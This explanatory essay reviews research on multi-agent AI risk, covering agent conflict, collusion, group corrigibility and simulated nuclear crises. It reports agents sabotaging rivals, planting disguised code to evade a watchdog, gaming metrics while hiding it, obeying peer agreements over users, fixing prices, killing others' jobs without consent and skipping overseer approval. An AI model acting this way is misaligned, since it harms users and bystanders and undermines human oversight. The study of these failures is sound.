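Companies want agents that can divide up large tasks, and they will train agents to communicate and delegate whether or not anyone calls this cooperative AI. Anderson expects this training to become more extensive and complex. Critch gave multi-agent research a low score partly because of the same expectation. If companies would develop an ability just as soon without outside researchers, those researchers' work on it does little harm and little good.

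Companies have less commercial incentive to build agents that are fair to outsiders, or ways of checking agreements between rival companies' systems, because much of the benefit goes to other people. OpenAI does now have a reason to work on one part of the problem, and is building training environments that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. That should reduce collusion among its own agents, but it helps less with a dispute between two companies whose agents both have authorised instructions and conflicting goals. Outside researchers could contribute most by working on such disputes and on ways for people to inspect what the agents agree to.

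Whether cooperative AI research lowers total risk also depends on whether conflict or collusion between AI systems is the larger danger to begin with. Suppose conflict has a 2% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and collusion has a separate 1% chance, and the research halves the first figure but raises the second by half. The total risk falls from about 3% to about 2.5%. If the starting figures were swapped, it would rise to about 3.5%.

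No experiment can measure those percentages, but one could show whether cooperative training can make agents better at settling disputes without also making them better at extortion and deception. Researchers could train two groups of equally capable agents, one with the proposed cooperative training and one without, then give both groups chances to settle disputes between owners, extort money from a weaker party, and profit by deceiving a human overseer. The tests should include agents from different companies, since copies of one model might collude for reasons unrelated to the training.

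The evidence would be favourable if the trained agents settled more disputes without making more threats, colluding more often or doing more harm to bystanders. It would be stronger if this held when collusion was very profitable and as the agents became more capable. If the agents improved equally at settling disputes and at deceiving the overseer, the critics would have a strong case against developing the ability to cooperate. Anderson notes that very few of the safety tests companies publish involve several agents, so neither side can yet point to such a result.

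## Do agents that behave well alone fail in groups?

Christiano and Shah expect much less trouble from a world of well-aligned AI systems than Critch does. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by comparing how one agent and a group handle the same task, then repeating the comparison with a more capable model to see whether the difference shrinks. Several teams did this in 2026, with stakes no higher than a broken server or a missed appointment in a simulated clinic.

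### A fight over one server

The worst behaviour appears in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In each episode, the researchers told three copies of one Claude model, working on the same server, to translate the same Python program into three other languages. At the start, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

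The agents quickly took the interference for deliberate obstruction. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and planted hostile code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog would leave it running.

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that their rivals had conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They then apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a person to decide.

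This is a large improvement, but the 98% figure measures only how the fights ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent had already won by force before it agreed to a truce. An administrator can restore a locked account, but if the first use of force had destroyed something irreplaceable, the truce would have come too late. The number of runs without any force is therefore more relevant to the risk of irreversible failure. Anthropic also warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

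Christiano could fairly say that these agents were never aligned. A user who asks for a program in Rust doesn't want malware on the company's server, and an agent that served its user would have stopped to ask what was going on. But an evaluator who had tested one agent on an otherwise empty server would probably have seen only diligent programming. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on single-agent tests than against Christiano's claim about alignment.

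Some of the peaceful endings were also less reassuring than they sound. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest over which language produced the best-performing program. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losing agents then honoured the agreement instead of following their users' instructions.

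### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often do the same thing at the same time. When Anthropic's researchers started 30 agents at once on a joint software project, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop".

The habit that leads to clashing names can also cause a more serious problem by exhausting a shared resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

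Economists call this kind of failure a tragedy of the commons. Asking more often probably helped each agent, whatever the others did. In a position paper presented at a 2026 machine learning workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that even aligned agents can cause such failures when they share finite resources, and that people need to design institutions for these agents. A rule limiting each agent to one request a minute would have prevented the flood, but someone with control over the system would have had to enforce it.

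Letting agents talk is not always enough to make them cooperate. Anthropic's agents could communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they still all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. This is odd for copies, because two players who are certain to make the same choice can only get 3 each or 1 each in the medical supplies example, so they should share. The agents either did not reason this way or did not rely on that reasoning.

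The agents cooperated easily, though, when people would have wanted them to compete. Three to eight agents sold the same product, which they bought wholesale for 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Suppose three sellers charge 16 and split 30 customers equally, so that each earns 60. A seller that cut its price to 15 could take all 30 customers and earn 150, at least until the others followed. That temptation normally keeps prices low. But when the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

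Newer models may be more inclined to collude. Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Two equally collusive models would differ by that much about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Andon Labs' explanation is that Fable 5 interacted far more with the other agents in general. If so, that tendency might make a model better at both ending fights and fixing prices.

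### Facts that stay private

Groups can also fail when their members want the same thing. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Bob. All four know the same two facts in Bob's favour, and each also knows one fact in Ann's favour that the others do not. Together they know four facts in Ann's favour, but if they discuss only what they all know, they will choose Bob. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and groups of people often get it wrong.

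Anthropic's researchers ran 400 such episodes for each model, with decisions about hiring, investment and property. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better of the two options about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent that held every fact was right nearly 100% of the time. The weaker groups did worse than the 50% expected from chance because the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong answer. Anthropic compares the result to research on human groups, whose discussions tend to settle on what all the members already knew. People either never mention the facts that only they hold, or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree.

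The researchers also tested the opposite skill, knowing when to distrust a colleague. An agent had to make decisions, such as choosing the faster of two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could catch the liar contradicting the others. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Mythos 5 also did well in the hiring task, which required listening to a lone colleague with the crucial fact, so it must have been better at telling when to trust, rather than just more suspicious or more trusting overall.

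This fits Hammond and colleagues' prediction that miscoordination will become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. It has little bearing on their other prediction, that greater capability will not remove conflict, because no agent in these tests gained from another's mistake.

### One agent for each person

Many agents will act for people who want different things but are not in conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared using one agent to act for all such people with giving each person a separate agent that could exchange messages with the others. The research, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five models from three companies.

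The results for two Claude models are below. For the computing budget and the software release, the percentages are the value of the work done as a share of the value of the best possible plan. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment in time and the clinic rebooked anyone displaced.

| What people shared | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent |
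|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A deadline for a software release | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A full clinic calendar | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

In the fourth setting, people ordered a meal or booked a trip together, and one of them made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a group of agents did.

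The causes varied. With the computing budget, no agent took charge of prioritizing jobs, and larger groups were more passive. As the number of Sonnet 5 agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. With the group orders, the requesting user's message had been forwarded to the ordering agent in 94–99% of cases, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47–67%. This was partly because the software could deliver messages too late.

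More conversation could make things worse. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they could not message one another and in 70% when they could. The agents that could not send messages could still read shared notes about patients, which may have contained most of the information they needed.

A cooperation failure in the strict sense leaves everybody worse off, which a lower total does not always mean. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than episodes of the same scenario without it, presumably because the agents cleared away less valuable work. The users who lost jobs would still have had reason to complain. A single agent that serves everyone avoids such disputes only because all the users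 gave it authority over their affairs, which rival companies or governments are unlikely to do.

Each setting had a different remedy. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, and groups of four or eight then did better than the single agent. For the software release, they told the agents the official order of priority and had the lead drop the last change, which raised both models to 97%. In the clinic, they instructed every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, above the single agent's 84%, though the single agent was not given those instructions.

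Having a lead agent barely improved the group orders, but blocking the final order until the agent placing it had read its messages did help. When the researchers reran failed episodes with this block, 73% of those with Opus 5 and 62% of those with Sonnet 5 succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when rerun without it.

These remedies are simple, which supports the view that cooperation problems are manageable. The agents already had most of the necessary skills and needed clearer priorities or a better messaging system. But the remedies all depended on somebody with authority over the shared system, such as the clinic or the operator of the ordering platform. Paliskara and colleagues point out that there may be no lead or added guidance when agents meet outside such a system.

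### A job that nobody owns

Even agents that all work for the same employer may behave worse as a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The targets were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

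No program could meet both targets. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Even with no false alarms, catching 27 of those cases would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had been told that a missed case was fatal, and the researchers wanted to see which target the agents would give up.

A single agent protected more patients than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed another 16 or 17 patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 5 with the older Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview, the most capable model, had the largest gap on this task but the smallest on another task in the same study.

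The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander leaves it to someone else to call for help. Each programmer had its own part to write, and the agents were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe. Those that noticed a problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Ordinary peer review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

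Critch's stories also involve harms for which no single machine is responsible. But no one could appoint a safety lead for all the companies in the Production Web, the way one employer can for its own team.

Dividing work among agents does not always make the results worse. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), two newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, took a programming test alone and as teams, each at two levels of effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and the difference in scores was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. The test measured performance and had no safety target for the agents to neglect.

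Groups can also do very well when the members need little from one another. Anthropic's researchers gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to search 15 software projects for security flaws. The group found 266, while agents working separately, with about a quarter as much computing, found 21. About half of the group's discoveries were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and the two methods were about equally efficient where both searched. Still, only 12 flaws were found by both methods. This is not reassuring for people worried about collusion, and Anderson notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack also used techniques that others had posted.

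### Agents that accept correction alone

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Much alignment research aims to build corrigible agents, but *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of individually corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group.

They start from an older model with one agent, which can act immediately, ask a human overseer for permission, or switch itself off. The overseer knows the true value of the action but sometimes makes mistakes. Let the agent's beliefs about that value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and let *β* measure how error-prone the overseer is. The agent asks for permission when

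|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² ÷ 2*β*

A very unsure agent (large *σ*²) benefits from asking. A confident agent, or one with an erratic overseer, benefits less. If *σ*² and *β* are both 1, the agent asks when *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Now suppose the agent is considering an advertising campaign that it expects to be worth 0.4. When it acts alone, it asks the marketing manager before launching. But if a second agent has already launched another campaign, running both adds 0.15 because the advertisements reinforce each other. The first campaign is now worth 0.55, which is above the limit, so the first agent launches it without asking, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

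Two agents can also provoke each other. In the paper's main example, each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. Each agent would ask for permission if the other were switched off. When both are active, they expect the following values, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second launches | Second asks |
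|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

The first agent does better by launching, whatever the second does. The second agent expects this and launches too, because 0.10 is more than 0.03. Their expected values are then −0.10 and 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had asked the manager. An agent that asks risks letting the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which it thinks is bad, and launching removes that risk.

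The result assumes that there is one overseer and that the agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate. They receive the same true payoff, so they differ only in what they believe, and each knows what the other believes. The overseer must also be fallible, because the agents would lose nothing by asking an overseer who always picked the best available option.

Agents remain corrigible as a group if the values of their actions simply add up, as they might for campaigns in unrelated markets. Agrawal and colleagues regard this as a fragile exception, and they found failures with many other ways of combining the values. Their theorem shows that a group of corrigible agents can be incorrigible, but not how often real groups would be. Communication might let the agents agree to wait, but it would also let them mislead each other.

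With two overseers the problem is probably harder. An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system therefore does best by making the choice it expects the other to make. Agrawal and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as a case of their theorem, but it is closer to the existential worry than the advertising example is, because both systems could be willing to obey their own governments and still leave them no time to give an order.

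### Does greater capability close the gap?

Newer models have worked better in groups, but the improvement has been uneven. Anthropic's researchers asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, most of which never became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but they did so by keeping out of one another's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the experiment, both worked on shared files and got its changes accepted.

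Anthropic concludes that coordination does not emerge from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent. But Mythos 5 did far better than older models at making peace and sharing facts, which may be a reason for more hope. A LessWrong post about the research, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, takes this more hopeful view but asks whether the improvement emerged on its own or Anthropic trained for it. Improvement without such training would count against the premise that cooperation will not come by default. If Anthropic had to train for it, the result would support that premise, but would also show that cooperation can be taught.

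Whether the gap between single agents and groups is closing can depend on how one measures it. With the shared computing budget, separate Opus 5 agents scored 34 points below a single Opus 5 agent, while the gap for Sonnet 5 was only 20 points, so the stronger model did worse in absolute terms. But the Opus 5 group scored 47% as high as its single agent and the Sonnet 5 group only 38%, so Opus 5 did better in relative terms. A model's performance as a single agent also doesn't predict its performance in a group. In the clinic scenarios where information arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol was the best of the five models as a single agent, at 93%, but dropped the most, to 57%, when each patient had a separate agent.

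Most of these groups consisted of copies of one model, which could bias the results in either direction. Copies may get along unusually well. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for members of their own model family than for other models. A truce between three copies of Mythos 5 may therefore be weak evidence that Claude and a rival company's system would reach one. But different models would be less likely to flood a queue or defect at the same moment.

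The evidence also comes mainly from one company's models, in simulations where nothing of value was at risk. If a mistake could start a war, agents might be more careful, or the pressure to act first might be much stronger. Experiments where a mistake means a lost meal order cannot show which would happen, and AI crisis simulations address the question more directly. The experiments do show, more narrowly, that a developer cannot learn how a group will behave by testing its members one at a time.

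The view that capable, aligned agents will work out cooperation for themselves would gain support if the gap between one agent and many shrank with each generation of models, on unrelated tasks and without special training. The gap would also have to shrink in groups that mixed different companies' models and served users with opposing interests. In experiments like the fight over the server, both the share of runs that ended badly and the share in which any agent used force would fall towards zero.

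Proponents of cooperative AI would be proved right if single agents kept improving while the gap persisted or moved unpredictably between tasks as it did for Mythos Preview. They would also have a good case if the gap closed only on the kinds of task developers had trained for. It would then matter whether developers had trained for the right situations before the stakes became high. If truces and cartels became more common together, as the results for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 suggest they might, the critics who fear collusion would have the strongest case.

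## Does AI make rivalry deadlier, and could the result be extinction?

When AI agents fight over a test server, an administrator can repair the damage, but no comparable authority can repair the damage from a conflict between governments. AI could make such conflicts much more dangerous without threatening humanity's survival, so evidence that it makes them more dangerous is not enough to show that it could lead to extinction.

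### A race to build the first powerful AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each team draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and *m*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

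Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If *m* is 0.5, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by two percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added 0.01 to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *m* ÷ 2*e*

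If this comes to more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

With *m* = 0.5 and enmity *e* = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. With *e* = 0.25, both choose complete safety, so the chance is zero. The technology is the same in both cases, and only the enmity differs. People make every decision, and the hostile teams' failure to cooperate leaves each with an expected payoff of 0.125, instead of the 0.5 each would have if both were completely safe.

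The result favours the critics who blame human rivalry, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend familiar remedies such as building trust and merging projects. But the technology matters too. If *m* were 2, skill would count for so much more than cutting corners that even the most hostile pair would choose complete safety. The number of competitors also matters. Five teams with an enmity of only 0.25 would face a 60% chance of disaster when *m* is 0.5.

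Better information makes disaster more likely in this model. Suppose both teams know each other's capability, enmity is 0.25, and the leader is ahead by 0.1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The other team could overtake it by going just below 0.3, but a win would then be worth slightly less than 0.3, and the team gets 0.3 on average by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.75). The smaller the lead, the lower the safety level the leader must choose to stay ahead. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42%, compared with zero under ignorance. Cooperative AI is meant to improve the ability to understand one's rivals, among other abilities, so this result is awkward for the field. However, the teams in the model cannot negotiate, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

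The model fits extinction less well than it fits smaller disasters. If the disaster would kill everyone, *e* = 1 means a team considers a rival's success as bad as the death of everyone, including its own members. Most governments would presumably prefer to lose the race. A team that understood the stakes should therefore have a low *e* and take more care, and the most reckless teams would be those that expected to survive a disaster or did not believe in it. The model also has a single winner, so it describes a race that might come before a multipolar scenario, not the dealings between AI systems within one.

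### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let AI make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations over 14 turns. In each simulation, copies of a single language model ran all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times.

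None of the models significantly reduced tensions during a simulation, even one that began without a conflict. In that peaceful scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched them in 7% of its actions. It justified one attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, but the difference between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that training strongly affects how readily a model escalates.

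The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent stepped back only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one.

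The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice by accident. The simulation gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was a mistake. At 10% per action, the chance of at least one accident in 20 such actions would be 88%. As in Critch's Flash War, a malfunction could start the final exchange, but in these games the models had first escalated the crisis close to that point.

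The rules encouraged this behaviour. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. The scoring left out good reasons to concede that a leader would have had if they valued the population's lives above victory. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The outcomes depended heavily on which models were playing. In a scenario about defending an ally, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of a strategic strike.

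Believable threats did not reliably keep the peace either. When Claude played against itself, each side had reason to take the other's statements seriously, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn. That was a single game, but it illustrates the concern that more credible commitments will not help if they are threats.

A much larger study had less alarming results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise governments in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%.

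Some of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne's counts games and the other counts single answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47% of games would include one. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the deadlines or how each side reacted to the other.

The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear threats or attacks also made up more of the advice to North Korea (31%) than to the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

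Other studies have found that small changes in presentation can affect the results. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion, and much less when they emphasised law and self-determination. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent found that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

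Restricting the options can also hide cooperation. In the original arms control questions from Jensen and colleagues, models could only cooperate or refuse. When the researchers repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" as an option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

### Are the models more warlike than people?

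An older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared AI models with human players, which neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues did. It gave 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated teams facing the same crisis. Nuclear weapons were not among the options.

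For each of 21 possible actions, the researchers compared how often the experts and the models chose it. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon select targets.

Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' results. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. A government that relied on such a model could not assume that telling it to be cautious would make its advice more cautious.

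Even if the models closely matched human players, that would not show what would happen in a real crisis. Players in a wargame know that nobody will die, whereas Payne thinks fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also says people may be less restrained than they seem, because the nuclear age has been short and nobody has seen how leaders would behave under greater pressure. Researchers have no record of language models managing real nuclear crises to check the simulations against.

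The simulations therefore give governments good reason to distrust AI advice in a crisis, but they do not show that AI is more warlike than people. A fairer test would give current models and experienced officials the same crises, let both negotiate freely, and count the losses from war in the score. It would also include people who receive AI advice, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear decisions.

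### Why the stock market recovered

Automated rivalry has already contributed to one very fast disaster outside a simulation, the flash crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms reacted to one another. Researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies peace and conflict, cite the crash as a precedent in an essay funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation.

The stock market recovered most of its losses the same afternoon. An automatic safeguard at a futures exchange had paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The companies whose shares had collapsed still had their factories, staff and customers, so buyers had something of value to return to.

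A war could lack all these advantages. No authority can halt both armies at once, as an exchange can halt trading, and a country that pauses alone may expose itself to attack. Nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. Cyber conflict is an intermediate case, because engineers could restore files from a backup within days, but replacing wrecked power station machinery might take years. In a scenario from SIPRI, one country's attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks succeed, while the other's defensive agent learns that striking back works better than waiting. If the attacks disabled a country's nuclear warning system, its leaders might have only minutes to decide what to do.

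Economic displacement would be slow enough for people to intervene, but they might not see the need. Traders could see within minutes, from falling share prices, that something was wrong. In the Production Web, goods get cheaper for years, so the early signs look like good news. A pause could also become too dangerous. Governments can close a stock exchange for a day without anyone going hungry, but they could not safely shut down automated companies that supplied most of the country's food and electricity. Recovery would be easier if people kept working farms, power stations and workshops that could operate without those companies.

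### What experts estimate

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance what form an existential catastrophe caused by AI would take, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents had to assume that such a catastrophe had happened and divide 100% among six explanations. One was a war between people that developments in AI had made worse. Three involved AI systems that took control or pursued the wrong goals, one was deliberate misuse, and the last was "other scenarios".

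The median for each of the five named scenarios, including war, was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Respondents disagreed strongly despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. Respondents also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6.

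None of these options describes cooperation failure between AI systems. The war scenario required deliberate human actions, and the survey took place before Critch published the Production Web. Some respondents may have counted multi-agent failures under "other scenarios", and others under the scenarios about misaligned AI. A survey co-author also conceded that the definition of an AI catastrophe was unclear and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

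More recent surveys give overall probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated in mid-2026 the chance that an AI-related catastrophe this century would kill more than 10% of all people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly. The median was 62% for a much smaller event, one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

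Killing 10% of humanity would still leave more than seven billion people. In an earlier tournament, the same institute asked separately about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed 10% of people by 2100 at 12%, and the chance of extinction at 3%. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other questions, gave 2.1% and 0.4%. Both groups thought extinction was several times less likely than the smaller catastrophe.

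Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of the chance that AI leads to extinction through war. If the chance of extinction from AI this century is 3%, and war accounts for an eighth of existential catastrophes from AI, the estimate is about 0.4%. Starting from the superforecasters' figure gives about 0.05%. The figures come from different people who answered different questions, and the earlier survey's definition of catastrophe included more than extinction. The estimates are useful mainly for showing that a person can take AI risk seriously and still think extinction through war is unlikely.

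Survey answers can depend on how a question is worded and how catastrophe is defined. In a survey by AI Impacts, half the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises this framing, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the 5% is extinction. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts in the 2026 prioritization study judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one. The experts placed competitive dynamics among the five most severe risks, which supports the concern about rivalry but is little evidence about extinction.

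### The missing steps

A failed negotiation between AI systems would have to lead to several further failures before it killed everyone. The table lists these steps in the case of war, with evidence that would make each one more or less plausible.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems control powerful weapons, or leaders follow their advice. | Governments automate retaliation, or officials rarely overrule AI in exercises. | Rivals can verify that people keep control, and officials reject bad advice. |
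| The systems fail to settle a dispute. | Current models from rival developers fight in crises that human teams resolve. | The models settle at least as often as people, even when striking first would pay. |
| Nobody stops the fighting in time. | In joint exercises, each side refuses to pause first. | Both sides' systems stop on command and stay stopped. |
| The destruction reaches everyone. | Realistic weapons could kill isolated and well-prepared groups. | Many groups would keep enough food, shelter and protection from disease. |
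| The few survivors cannot recover. | Automated forces can repair themselves and keep attacking without people. | The machines soon break down without human labour and supplies. |

The first three steps could produce a terrible war, and researchers can study them with simulations and exercises. The fourth is much harder to support. A war would have to kill about 99.99994% of the world's eight billion people to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. A war that killed 99% would leave 80 million. Proponents therefore need evidence about weapons, climate and food as well as about bargaining.

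Unlike most weapons, pathogens could spread to places that nobody had attacked. SIPRI's researchers imagine this happening without a war, when AI agents that run a laboratory fail to coordinate on safety standards and accidentally release a dangerous microbe. The release would threaten extinction only if the disease was extremely deadly and could reach isolated groups before they protected themselves. Biologists are better placed than AI researchers to judge whether such a disease is possible.

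Most studies of interacting AI describe harms smaller than extinction. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) looked specifically for failures that could affect a large part of society. Their two detailed scenarios concern an electricity grid and a welfare system in which AI agents end up scoring citizens. A long blackout could kill many people, but other regions could send help. To show that a blackout could be an existential catastrophe, researchers would have to explain why it would spread to every grid and why nobody could restart any of them.

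AI differs most from earlier weapons at the fifth step. A bomb can explode only once, but machines that could mine, manufacture and repair one another might continue a war without people. Engineers could test how close this is by measuring how long automated factories and armed robots keep working without human maintenance or imported parts. If that time stayed at days or weeks, the survivors of even a very destructive war would have a chance to rebuild.

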